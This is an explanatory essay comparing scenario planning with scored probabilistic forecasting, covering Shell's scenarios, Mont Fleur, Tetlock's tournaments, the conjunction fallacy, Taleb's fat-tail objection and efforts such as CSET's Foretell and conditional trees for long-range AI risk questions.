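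Managers can change the formal part of the conversation fairly easily, by setting agendas, choosing budgeting systems and calling strategy reviews. The informal part is harder to reach, but van der Heijden thought it had more influence on what people believe. It arises by itself, so it deals with whatever people are puzzling over. When staff complain that meetings are useless, the usual response is to hold fewer, which leaves even more of the strategy to chance encounters. Lang compares these conversations to the infrastructure of a city, and emphasizes that the formal and informal parts shape each other.

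Scenarios can pass from one to the other if people find them easy to retell. Van der Heijden therefore wanted them to be simple, with short, memorable names. He also admired Shell's rule that anyone who wanted top management to approve a new project had to evaluate its economics against each of the current scenarios. Managers far from head office had to get out the scenario book whenever they wanted money, so the scenarios entered everyday discussion.

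Such a rule guarantees that people will use the scenarios, but a manager who has already settled on a project can avoid thinking with them by adjusting his assumptions until it looks profitable in every one. Shell's experience with van der Heijden's consultancy unit suggests that good habits also fade easily. In four years the unit worked with some 40 operating companies and business units, and demand was so strong that top management worried that local managers were abdicating their responsibilities. Yet when Shell checked two to three years after a project, *Strategy Reviews as Learning* reports, "there was not a trace left" of the more disciplined methods. The consultants had often helped with the problem at hand, but they had not changed how those managers talked on their own, which was what van der Heijden most wanted to do. He conceded that Shell had found it hard, outside a few celebrated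 cases, to link scenarios to better results.

### Four strategies in four futures

Managers can also use scenarios to test strategies, by trying out each strategy in every scenario. Van der Heijden called this wind-tunnelling. Bradfield describes an Indian company, the world's largest maker of files, that was facing stronger competition from China. It had always put its money into products and factories and left marketing to its distributors, since "everyone knows our products". When the managers drew their business as a loop of causes and tested it against the scenarios, they saw that they now had to spend money on marketing as well.

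For comparing several strategies, van der Heijden used a table with a row for each strategy and a column for each scenario. His example is a multinational company in South Africa that was under pressure to leave the country in the early 1990s. It could withdraw, continue as it was, make only short-term investments or invest for the long term. The scenarios came from Mont Fleur, a conference center outside Cape Town where 22 politicians, activists, academics and business people met in 1991 and 1992. Reos Partners' *Mont Fleur Scenarios* (2005) summarizes the four futures they described:

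- **Ostrich:** the government avoids a negotiated settlement and remains unrepresentative.
- **Lame Duck:** there is a settlement, but the transition is slow and the new government is too weak to act.
- **Icarus:** a popular new government takes over quickly and spends more than the country can afford.
- **Flight of the Flamingos:** sound policies lead to gradual, inclusive growth.

The figures below are invented to show how the method works. They give the company's gain or loss over ten years in millions of dollars.

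| Strategy | Ostrich | Lame Duck | Icarus | Flamingos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Continue as is | −10 | 5 | −5 | 30 |
| Short-term investments | −5 | 10 | 15 | 35 |
| Long-term investments | −60 | −20 | −50 | 120 |

Managers read the table along the rows. Withdrawal brings in the same modest sum whatever happens. Long-term investment earns a very large profit in one future and loses money in the other three. Short-term investment ranges from a small loss to a fair profit, partly because in Icarus the company earns its money back during the spending boom, before the crash. The range of results along a row shows how risky the strategy is. Van der Heijden would also have judged each box by how well the strategy suited the company's strengths and culture.

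The company can already drop the strategy of continuing as is, because short-term investment does better in all four columns, whichever future is most likely. None of the remaining three strategies beats another in all four columns. A team that named Flamingos the most likely scenario would now look only at the last column, choose long-term investment and forget about the possible loss of $60 million. This is why van der Heijden would not let planners name a most likely scenario. He wanted them to keep the uncertainty in view until they made the decision.

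His next step was to improve the strategies. Suppose the company buys land and trains staff now, but builds its factory only once a settlement has held and the government's budget looks sound. This staged plan might lose 10 in Ostrich, earn 5 in Lame Duck, break even in Icarus and earn 80 in Flamingos. Its largest gain is two-thirds that of long-term investment, but its largest loss is only a sixth as big. A team that had picked the best of the four original strategies would not have found this plan.

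But the company still has to choose between the staged plan and short-term investment. The staged plan is better by 45 in Flamingos and worse by between 5 and 15 in each of the other scenarios. The staged plan has the higher average result if the chance of Flamingos is above one in four, and short-term investment does if it is below one in ten. The managers need a rough idea of that chance, though not an exact probability, and if they refuse to discuss it they will rely on one anyway.

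Planners also make some judgment of likelihood when they choose the columns. Van der Heijden remarked that a worldwide nuclear war was not impossible, but few organizations would include it in their planning. He wanted scenarios to be plausible and practical as planning assumptions. That is reasonable for a company that could do nothing about a nuclear war, but it means the range of results in a row covers only the futures the planners thought worth including.

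### Whose insight?

Wack and van der Heijden both interviewed managers about their worries, and both thought managers had to build their own new view. They differed over where the insight comes from. Wack's team reached its conclusion about oil first and then tried to get the managers to see it. Van der Heijden's facilitator starts with less of an answer and helps the group put together what its members half know. Wack also set out to destroy the old view, while van der Heijden kept it as one view among others.

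A group is therefore less dependent on one persuasive planner, who may be wrong. It is also less likely to hear anything as definite as Wack's warning about oil. If nobody at Shell had compared the producers' reserves with their need for income, people in a workshop could have talked for days without discovering that cheap oil was about to end, because they could combine only what they already knew or what someone had thought to bring in.

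Burt offers some evidence for the group's role. In a field study, he found that talking while building scenarios gave people a new understanding of past events, which they had seen without grasping their significance. He contrasts this with Wack's account of reperception, which starts from the predictable parts of the future. The contrast is only partial, because Wack's predetermined elements also begin with something that has already happened, like the rain on the upper Ganges. In Wack's account, though, the planner works out what the rain means, while the people in Burt's study worked out what past events meant by talking.

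In *The Critical Role of History in Scenario Thinking*, Bradfield, Derbyshire and Wright (2016) suggest why this might happen. People who disagree about the future often disagree about why past events turned out as they did, and arguing about the past brings out their reasons. They can at least check an interpretation of the past against some facts. But a group can also agree on a bad interpretation, and its members would feel that they had finally understood something.

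### Other people's scenarios

Van der Heijden concluded that scenarios written for one organization are of little use to another, because the work of connecting ideas happens in the group. He wrote that outsiders mostly find them "uninteresting and dull" and that they would suit someone else's needs only by pure coincidence. He said it was well documented that scenarios mean less to people who did not help write them, but he cited no study.

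His own example weakens his argument. The multinational in his table did not write the Mont Fleur scenarios. The team that did was thinking about the whole country, not one company's investments. Many other outsiders also found the scenarios interesting. The team published a fourteen-page report as a newspaper insert, made a half-hour video and presented the scenarios to more than fifty groups. After hearing about them, the country's president, F. W. de Klerk, reportedly said "I am not an Ostrich." Reos Partners, a consultancy that uses such methods, says that at least one political party reconsidered its approach to the constitutional negotiations.

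According to Ethik und Militär's *Transformative Scenario Planning* (2018), Mont Fleur's organizers first wanted an opposition answer to a set of scenarios prepared at the mining company Anglo American. The article also credits the Anglo American scenarios with helping white South Africans to accept that the country had to change.

South Africans did not have to write these stories to care about them, because the stories were about their own future while it was still undecided. The important thing seems to be that a scenario deals with something its audience already worries about, and having them help write it is one way to make sure of that. Workshop participants may still have gained more than newspaper readers did. Reos Partners reports that participants formed connections across party lines, which readers could not have done.

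*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes a program that generates scenarios by search, with very little human drafting. An analyst first writes down the present situation, the events that could follow, what each actor wants, what the organization cares about and what it expects to happen. The program then searches the possible chains of events up to a set length and returns one story for each different outcome it can reach. It discards a story if nothing the organization cares about has changed by the end, or if the ending is the expected one. In a simplified version of Shell's oil crisis, war breaks out and the United States resupplies Israel. The program rejects a story that stops there, because importing countries can still buy oil as before, but keeps one in which an embargo follows.

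In a test with six countries, any of 15 pairs might go to war, which gives 32,768 possible combinations of wars, far more than any workshop could discuss. Starting from the situation on January 1, 2021 and allowing five events, the program returned eight stories. Together, they included all three wars that broke out between these countries over the next five years. In a second test, on shipping routes, the stories included the blockage of the Suez Canal in 2021 and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024. These results are less impressive than they would have been in 2021, because Abdelwahed and colleagues already knew what had happened when they designed the tests.

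The tests also measured whether the stories included real events, not whether readers learned anything. The program's check for relevance doesn't measure learning either, since a story can include a change to something an organization cares about and still not interest anyone there. Research on language models comes closer to van der Heijden's question. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) cites experiments by Kanis and colleagues in which people who used a language model changed the breadth and depth of their mental picture of a strategic problem. Their predictions did not necessarily become more accurate, especially when they had little time. So people can change their minds with a language model's help and without a group, although the people in these experiments were working on decisions individually, not reading finished scenarios.

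Van der Heijden says in his book that good scenario projects take months, whereas an analyst can rerun Polyscene whenever conditions change. If he was right about how scenarios work, people would have spent much of the time saved learning from one another. They still need to talk, though, because somebody has to specify for the program what the organization cares about, what it expects and what the other actors want. Managers who answered those questions together would probably find that they disagreed.

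## The forecasters' case: a scenario without a probability can mislead

Van der Heijden would not let planners name a most likely scenario, because he thought nobody could say how likely a scenario was. In his view, a probability makes sense only for an event that belongs to a set with known statistics, such as days of weather or throws of dice. Strategy mostly concerns events that have never happened. When managers have to put a probability on one, they reason by analogy that almost everyone will use the Internet because almost everyone took to the telephone, or that Europe will adopt a common currency because it managed to create a common market. Van der Heijden saw no way to check such analogies and called the resulting probabilities "untestable, arbitrary, and meaningless".

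He wrote this in 1997, and both predictions came true. But the managers may have been lucky, so this does not vindicate them. Finding out whether people who reason like this deserve any trust requires collecting and scoring many of their predictions, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock had been doing since 1984.

### Many forecasts, one forecaster

A probability for a unique event has a meaning because a person can compare it with a lottery. Suppose a manager gives the common currency a probability of 0.7, and she can bet either on the currency or on drawing a red ball from a bag of 100 balls, for the same prize. She should bet on the currency if 60 of the balls are red, and on the bag if 80 are. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) likewise argue that analysts always have a coherent basis for putting their uncertainty into numbers, however subjective it is.

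Testing the probability is harder, because a single outcome cannot show whether 0.7 was right. Forecasters reply that we can test the forecaster instead, as we do with the weather. A currency union, a coup and an election have little in common, but if one forecaster gives probabilities for hundreds of such events, we can check her calibration by seeing whether the events she gave a 0.7 chance happened about 70% of the time.

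Tetlock's first large study ran until 2003 and collected about 28,000 predictions from experts on politics and economics. Collins writes in *Expert Political judgment* that a typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and the expert divided ten points among them. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* reports that the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same.

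PanAm Post's *why experts almost always get it wrong* (2019) goes too far when it says that monkeys throwing darts would have beaten 284 experts. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues complain that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did. The study did find that experts struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields.

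Tetlock had shown that subjective probabilities can be tested, but the experts had done badly enough on the test for van der Heijden to cite it himself. Better evidence for forecasting came from a contest that IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university teams put probabilities on more than 500 events. One question, released in September 2011, was who would become president of Russia in 2012.

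The winning team was the Good Judgment Project, in which Tetlock worked with Barbara Mellers and others. It recruited thousands of volunteers, trained them in probability, and put some of them in teams. It combined their forecasts with a formula that gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the project won every year by a wide margin, and that its combined forecasts favored the correct outcome 86% of the time.

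At the end of each year the project picked the best 2% of its forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, and had them work together. They stayed accurate year after year, on hundreds of questions about many subjects. If they had merely been lucky, their scores should have slipped back towards the average.

The second digit of the superforecasters' probabilities also carried information. Mellers and colleagues describe a test in which researchers rounded the probabilities to the nearest tenth, so that 0.53 became 0.5 and 0.88 became 0.9. The rounded forecasts were significantly less accurate.

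This is a strong answer to van der Heijden, but only for questions like those in the contest. The organizers chose questions that would have answers soon, about events that specialists thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. A company deciding whether to build a refinery has to look much further ahead.

### Twenty-five years ahead

Tetlock had also asked longer-range questions. In 1988 he gave 13 people a list of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, and asked how likely each was to declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he put similar questions to 34 people and added questions on 40 possible changes to national borders. The last forecasts ran to 2022. The table gives the average Brier scores, where lower is better.

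| Subject | Years ahead | Specialists | Other forecasters | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| New nuclear powers | 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| New nuclear powers | 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Border changes | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Border changes | 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Border changes | 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The last column shows the score for giving every case the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which a change occurred. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so this is a demanding benchmark. The nuclear specialists beat it comfortably at 10 and 25 years. On average, they gave a 25-year probability of 72% to the countries that went on to test a bomb and 9% to those that did not. On borders, the specialists did no better than the other forecasters, and by 25 years both groups were only slightly ahead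 of the benchmark.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that this can prove little. They chose subjects that change slowly to give forecasters a reasonable chance, and they describe the questions as easy and the period as placid. Only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers. The 1988 group included just four specialists. Participants spent about a minute on each country and had to answer in tenths, so 65% of answers were zero.

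The study is still evidence that some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, which many skeptics had thought impossible. Its best results are for an outcome with visible causes, such as an active weapons program and a government that feels threatened. It gives much less reason to trust a probability that a whole industry will take a particular shape, which is the kind of thing a planner usually wants to know.

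The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within the next 25 years. The nuclear specialists' average estimate was 11%, and the others' was 18%. No such attack occurred, so the specialists got the better score. If one had occurred before 2007, they would have got the worse score, 0.85 against 0.73. But we can learn little from the outcome about which group judged the danger better. Even if the true risk had been 5% a year, the world would have had a 28% chance of getting through those 25 years without an attack. Van der Heijden's word "untestable" is close to right for a single rare catastrophe.

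### Ten likely steps

Forecasters also worry about how a good story affects people's judgment. Their argument starts from the conjunction rule, under which the probability of two things both happening can't be higher than the probability of either one. For example, every future with both an oil embargo and a recession is also a future with a recession. Adding a detail to a scenario therefore lowers its probability, or at best leaves it unchanged, but it also makes the scenario more convincing.

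Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed this with a description of an imaginary woman, Linda, who is 31, outspoken and bright, studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most of them (85%) chose the second answer, which must be wrong because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When students chose which statement to bet on, 56% still got it wrong. On a version that asked for ratings, 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the same mistake.

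In another experiment, they told students that a health survey had picked a man, Mr. F., at random. 58% of the students wrongly said it was more probable that he'd had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he'd had a heart attack. When the man over 55 was instead a second, unrelated man, the share of errors fell to 29%. The error was twice as common when one fact seemed to explain the other, and a scenario consists of facts that explain one another.

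Experience with forecasting did not remove the effect. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and typically answered 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend relations. They typically answered 0.47%, more than three times as high.

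A scenario planner can read this last result more charitably. No forecaster saw both versions, so none contradicted herself. Perhaps the first group never thought of Poland, in which case its estimate was too low and the longer version supplied something useful. Tversky and Kahneman partly agree. They say that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using scenarios as the main way to judge probability. The charitable reading also doesn't explain the answers about Linda or Mr. F., because those students saw both statements.

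The effect grows with the length of the story. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has a probability of 0.8 given that all the earlier ones have happened. The probability that the first two steps both happen is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. For the first five it is 0.33, and for all ten it is about 0.11. A reader could correctly judge every step likely and still end up believing a story that has only about one chance in nine of coming true. Wack used the same arithmetic in his three-miracles scenario to discredit his managers' plans, but it applies equally to scenarios that a planner likes.

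However, 0.11 is the probability of that exact story. Its ending may be much more likely, because events could reach it by other routes. People tend to underestimate outcomes that can come about in many ways. If a plan could fail in ten independent ways, each with a probability of 5%, it has a 40% chance of failing. A planner who describes one of those failures in detail may persuade managers that it is likely while leaving them too confident in the plan as a whole.

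### The forecasts inside a scenario

Fildes, who works on forecasting methods, thinks scenario planners make forecasts all the time without admitting it. They want scenarios to be plausible and consistent, and both requirements depend on forecasts. A planner who rejects a scenario as implausible has judged it too improbable, and one who includes an ageing population in every scenario has forecast that the population will age. A planner who says, on grounds of consistency, that oil prices can't triple while consumption soars is relying on an estimate of how buyers respond to prices. In Fildes's view, any scenario worth having includes such forecasts, each with its own uncertainty, and a story that combines them all will inevitably have a low probability.

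Van der Heijden would have accepted some of this. He wanted scenario thinkers to concentrate on whatever is partly predictable, and he left nuclear war out of most companies' planning. But he did not ask planners to write these judgments down as probabilities, and a judgment that nobody writes down is hard to challenge and impossible to score later.

Fildes makes a similar complaint. Planners often suggest that a set of three or four scenarios covers the range of what could happen, but he knows of few if any attempts to test this. A planner who says that the oil price will stay between the extremes of her scenarios has made a forecast. If she also said how confident she was, and did this for twenty clients, someone could check her record.

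He then asks why anyone should work out what would follow from a scenario if it is "merely a convincing fairy tale". He thinks doing so may even be dangerous, because people believe a better story more readily, and a company may choose a policy that suits the story but does badly in the actual future.

### Testing a plan and paying for it

The best reply to Fildes is that a test condition need not be likely, whether in a wind tunnel or in a set of scenarios. A scenario can show a company that it would run out of cash if two of its customers failed in the same month. The company has then learned something true about itself, even if those customers never fail. Van der Heijden's use of several scenarios also gives some protection against the danger Fildes describes, because a plan that suits only one scenario will do badly in the others.

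This reply justifies exploring unlikely futures, but it doesn't help managers decide what to do about the weaknesses they find. How much to spend on a weakness depends on how likely the damage is. Suppose a port company discovers that a severe storm surge would cause $200 million of damage, and that raising the quay for $10 million would prevent all of it. On financial grounds alone, the work is worth its cost if the chance of such a surge during the life of the quay is above 5%. If the chance is 1%, the company should spend no more than $2 million.

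Sometimes a very rough probability estimate is enough. If the company could protect itself by moving its electrical equipment upstairs for $100,000, the work would be worth doing at any probability above 1 in 2,000, and the managers might agree within minutes that the risk is higher than that. A better estimate matters more when protection is expensive and the rough estimate is close to the probability at which protection becomes worth the money. A company with many weaknesses also has to decide which to fix first, and ranking them by damage alone would put the most extreme scenario at the top, however unlikely it was.

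### Whether a number ends the discussion

Some scenario planners fear that giving a scenario a probability will stop people thinking about it. If Shell's planners had written "5%" beside the oil price collapse in 1985, managers might have moved on without asking what they would do if it happened. Friedman et al. (2018) report a related worry among scholars and intelligence officers, that explicit probabilities give subjective judgments an illusion of rigor.

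But vague words can also end a discussion too early. In 1961 President Kennedy asked his military chiefs to assess a plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. According to Mellers and colleagues, the chiefs put its chance of success at about 30%, but their written report said it had "a fair chance". The officer who wrote the report later said they'd thought people would take this to mean "not too good". Kennedy reportedly took it more favorably, and the invasion failed. If the chiefs had given him the 30% figure, he could have questioned it.

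Using numbers didn't stop the volunteers in the Good Judgment Project from thinking either. Those who worked in teams, where they could share information and answer one another's questions, were more accurate than those who worked alone. Changing one's forecast often was the behavior that best predicted accuracy. But these people had volunteered to forecast and knew they would be scored. Managers in a strategy meeting may stop discussing a scenario once it has a probability. That is a good reason to explore a scenario before putting a number on it, but not to leave the number out altogether.

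### Rare extremes

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader known for his book *The Black Swan*, makes a more technical objection. He does not champion scenario planning, but his argument would help its defenders, because it implies that we can learn very little from a good forecasting record about the events that matter most.

It concerns quantities with fat tails, meaning that a few extreme cases account for most of the total, as with deaths in pandemics and wars. People's heights, by contrast, cluster around an average that a small sample is enough to estimate. In the simplest fat-tailed distributions, the chance that an event exceeds a size *x* is proportional to *x*^−α, and a smaller α means a fatter tail. If α is 1, an event ten times as large is only ten times as rare. Each tenfold increase in size then adds as much to the average as the one before, so the average grows without limit.

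In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) estimate that the tail exponent α for pandemic deaths is below 1, which means the theoretical average is infinite. The world's population limits the deaths in practice, but that limit is so high that past averages are a poor guide. Even when α is about 1.13, they say, it takes 100 trillion observations to estimate an average as reliably as 30 observations would for a quantity that follows a bell curve. They call it a "masquerade" to assess such dangers with forecasting tournaments.

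Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, answered that the tournaments were never meant for this. They concede that there are good statistical reasons to expect their methods to help less as events get rarer, and that nobody has tested at what point they stop helping. But they think Taleb's side needs probabilities too, because nobody can prepare for every danger that someone can describe. Without some way to dismiss the least likely dangers, anybody with a frightening story could block a new technology. Their examples are genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator.

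In *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) replied that a tournament question asks only whether an event will pass some threshold, which is very different from asking how bad it will be. For a threshold *K*, they write the expected loss from events above it as

*K* × P(*X* > *K*) + ∫ P(*X* > *x*) d*x*, with the integral running from *K* to infinity.

The first part is the threshold multiplied by the chance of passing it. The second part adds whatever lies beyond the threshold. Suppose two kinds of disaster each have a 10% chance of killing more than 1,000 people. The first part is 100 deaths for both. If the first disaster's tail follows the simple formula with an α of 3, its total is 150 deaths. If the second's follows it with an α of 1.1, its total is 1,100. A forecaster who answers "10%" for both is right, but hasn't shown that the second disaster is about seven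 times as deadly by this measure.

Taleb is right about this, so the superforecasters' record is not evidence that anyone can judge the scale of a rare catastrophe. Taleb and colleagues are less convincing when they doubt that better probabilities help anyone. They ask what practical difference it would make to raise the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%. Often it would make none. Tetlock and colleagues give a better example. They ask what a prudent president would have done in the fall of 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. A change that large could justify buying masks and ventilators that would have seemed wasteful before.

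Taleb's argument also supports scenario planners less than it first seems to. He would replace tournaments with a statistical study of extremes, which needs records of past wars, floods or pandemics. No such records exist for a kind of disaster that has never happened, and a planner with a vivid story about one has no better basis for estimating its scale than a forecaster does.

Even where the records exist, someone has to decide how much protection to buy. Taleb and colleagues praise the Netherlands for designing its dykes for extreme seas, including some worse than any on record, rather than average ones. A scenario in which the sea breaks through could show the Dutch which towns would flood and which roads people would need to escape. But a dyke can always be built higher, and to choose a height, the engineers have to decide which floods are too unlikely to justify the cost of keeping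 them out.

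## The case for combining scenarios with scored forecasts

J. Peter Scoblic, of the think tank New America, and Philip Tetlock think governments planning for wars and rival powers need both scenarios and probabilities, as dyke engineers do. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) proposes using scenarios to decide which questions to ask, and forecasts to show which scenario is approaching.

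Their example is four scenarios for China in 2050 that RAND published in 2020. "Triumphant China" dominates the world, "Ascendant China" leads in Asia and some other regions, "Stagnant China" suffers slow growth and unrest, and "Imploding China" faces a crisis that threatens its existence. An official who reads all four learns that China may rise, fall or do something in between, which is hard to act on. Forecasts have the opposite problem of being too narrow. A skilled forecaster can estimate the chance that a skirmish in the South China Sea will kill at least two Americans by December 31, but the official wants to know how far China will threaten American interests over several decades.

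### From a scenario to a dated question

The team first writes scenarios in the ordinary way. For each one, it asks what it would expect to see in the next few years if the world were heading that way. It then turns these signs into questions that pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning someone who could see the future could answer them without asking for clarification. "Will I fall in love?" fails, but "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes.

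For the Triumphant China scenario, Scoblic and Tetlock suggest asking whether China will control Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020. They would also ask whether China's economy will grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its state television network will overtake Voice of America among African viewers. Forecasters assign probabilities to the possible answers and update them. As the forecasts change and the outcomes become known, analysts revise the scenarios and write new questions.

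If forecasters raised their estimate of the chance of China taking Itu Aba from 10% to 20%, the American navy would want to know at once, but the change would be little evidence about 2050. If every forecast in the cluster moved the same way, the government might have reason to rethink its strategy.

Intelligence agencies have long done something similar. In the early 1960s, American analysts listed actions, such as large troop maneuvers, that might come before a communist attack. Scoblic and Tetlock see weaknesses in such lists because people who have imagined a scenario tend to find signs of it and are poor judges of which events matter. A precise forecasting question defines a "large" maneuver in advance, so people can't argue about the definition afterwards. A forecast can also warn analysts before the event, because the estimated probability of a maneuver may rise before any troops move.

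### How much a sign should change the view

Suppose a team gives scenario A a probability of 0.3 and scenario B 0.7. It chooses a sign that has a 0.6 chance of appearing within a year under A and a 0.2 chance under B. Out of 100 possible futures, 30 follow A, and 18 of those show the sign. The other 70 follow B, and 14 of those show it. If the sign appears, 32 futures remain possible, so the probability of A rises to 18/32, or about 0.56. If the year passes without the sign, 68 futures remain, 12 of which follow A, so the probability of A falls to 12/68, or about 0.18.

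A second sign that is as likely as the first under each scenario would raise the probability of A from 0.56 to 0.79, provided the two signs are independent within each scenario. If the second sign only measures the same thing again, the probability should stay at 0.56, so a cluster needs questions that measure different things.

The team can also update before it knows whether the sign will appear. Its own estimates imply a 32% chance of seeing the sign. If forecasters it trusts put that chance at 50%, the team should raise its probability for A to 0.37, halfway between A's probability without the sign (0.18) and with it (0.56).

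This method fails if neither scenario describes the true future. The probabilities 0.3 and 0.7 add up to 1, so the team has left none for any other future. Suppose the world is heading for a future nobody described, in which signs of this kind are common. After seeing four of them, the team would give A a probability of 0.97, although A is false, because A fits the signs better than B does.

The team could reserve some probability for "something else", but it would then have to say how likely each sign is in a future it has not imagined. Watching for surprises is easier. Suppose an event occurs that had a 5% chance under A and a 2% chance under B. Bayes' rule raises the probability of A from 0.3 to 0.52. But the team had given the event only about a 3% chance overall, so it should also ask whether it needs a new scenario.

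### Georgetown's indices

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, tried a simplified version of the proposal on a forecasting site called Foretell. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) describes three scenarios for 2025. In "Tense Economic-Security Balance", tensions between the United States and China rise while the American AI industry booms. In "Virtually Integrated", the industry booms and tensions ease. In "Domestic & Securitized", tensions rise and the industry declines and grows more dependent on defense money. The researchers left out the fourth combination, falling tensions and a declining industry, because they and the experts they consulted thought it unlikely.

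The researchers broke each scenario into predictors, such as rising tensions, and found statistics to measure each one. For tensions, they used trade, visas for Chinese nationals, American opinion of China and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace. Foretell's roughly 1,000 forecasters, most of them graduate students, predicted future values of these statistics. The researchers compared these predictions with a projection of the past trend, then divided the gap by the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval to get a score. For trade in 2021, the crowd expected $505 billion, which was $142 billion below the projection. The interval was $156 billion wide, so the score was 0.9. The average score for the four measures of tension was 0.6.

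Page and colleagues concluded that the two scenarios with rising tensions were the likeliest. They did not calculate a total for each scenario, because a total would have magnified any errors in choosing and weighting the statistics. Their own table supports this caution. The crowd's forecast for remote software engineering jobs was so far above trend that it scored 5.2. A plain average of the scores would have ranked Virtually Integrated first with that forecast included and last without it.

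The crowd did fairly well on the individual statistics. According to CSET's *Crowd Outperforms Projections from Historical Data in Early Results*, its average error on the first 16 questions to be settled was 0.34, against 0.55 for projections from historical data. Some questions stayed open during the period they asked about, so a few forecasters may have seen part of the answer. The crowd was badly wrong about the Defense Department's spending on AI, which it expected to be well above trend but which came in below. Higher defense spending was one of the two predictors used to conclude which scenarios were most likely. A crowd can beat the trend on most questions and still point to the wrong scenario if it gets an important question wrong.

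### Conditional trees

CSET's researchers chose their signs by judgment. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock also works, tried to measure which signs are worth watching. The long-range question in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) was whether AI will cause human extinction (defined as a population below 5,000) by 2100.

They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person estimated the probability of extinction and then named earlier events that would change the estimate a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening. A writing team turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their probability of extinction.

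The researchers used these estimates to calculate how much of a person's uncertainty about extinction each answer would remove on average. A dramatic event scores low if it almost certainly won't happen, and so does a likely event that would change nobody's mind. By a similar calculation, the sign in the example with A and B would remove about 12% of the uncertainty.

In a smaller set that the superforecasters studied closely, the questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting sites. That was a fairly low bar, because the popular questions were not written for this purpose. The best question for 2030 still removed only 3.55% of the uncertainty. That question was whether AI systems would be shutting large numbers of people out of things like bank accounts, elections or the internet, and one forecaster's strong opinion accounted for much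 of its score.

The researchers also surveyed 11 experts who were more worried about AI. On average, these experts put the chance of extinction at 17%, while the superforecasters put it at 0.25%. The experts thought questions about 2030 would remove 0.63% of their uncertainty, compared with 5.9% for questions about 2050 to 2070. If they are right, most of the useful signs will come decades from now, which is a serious problem for a method that relies on early signs.

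The two groups also found different events informative. Learning whether anyone had built a safe AI with human-level abilities by 2070 would remove almost 15% of the experts' uncertainty but only 0.4% of the superforecasters'. In an earlier project by the institute, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the most informative questions for each side were also fairly distinct. Both studies were small, but they suggest that people who disagree about a danger may watch the same events without coming to agree.

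McCaslin and colleagues also warn that nobody knows how accurate such conditional estimates are. Many forecasters initially gave answers implying that extinction together with some earlier event was more likely than extinction alone, which is a conjunction error.

The work was also laborious, although software can now do some of it. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) built a system of AI agents that wrote 1,499 forecasting questions, about 96% of them unambiguous, and resolved them several months later. That makes questions easier to write, but someone still has to work out which ones are informative.

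*Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a more recent method by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman of RAND and the forecasting site Metaculus, combines the two designs. A team breaks its scenarios into driving forces and signs, chooses the forecasting questions whose answers would be most informative, and feeds the forecasts back into the scenarios. If an answer contradicts a key assumption, the team reconsiders the scenarios.

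The RAND program behind this method, the successor to Foretell, has closed. RAND's archive lists 3,433 forecasters and 298 scored questions. Recruiting forecasters may be easier than getting officials to use their work. fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking* cites a study in which policymakers essentially ignored the results of two government forecasting efforts.

### Objections from both sides

Van der Heijden's objection to naming a most likely scenario applies here, since managers who see 0.7 beside scenario B may prepare for B and forget A. Page and colleagues recommend something close to this, writing that as one scenario becomes more probable, policy should target it more and hedge less against the others. Hedging costs money, so their advice is sensible if the probabilities are good. But CSET had dropped one scenario as unlikely before the crowd made any forecasts.

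Questions with dates also favor things that people already count. CSET could measure tension through visas and trade, but not through how much two governments trust each other. The worried experts rated the 2030 questions low, which supports this objection, since what people can check soon may not be what matters most.

Not all scenario scholars reject numbers. Chermack and colleagues welcome a method by Smit and Moraitis that combines scenarios with game theory. The method helps a company calculate, for example, whether to build an airport extension in stages or commit to it early.

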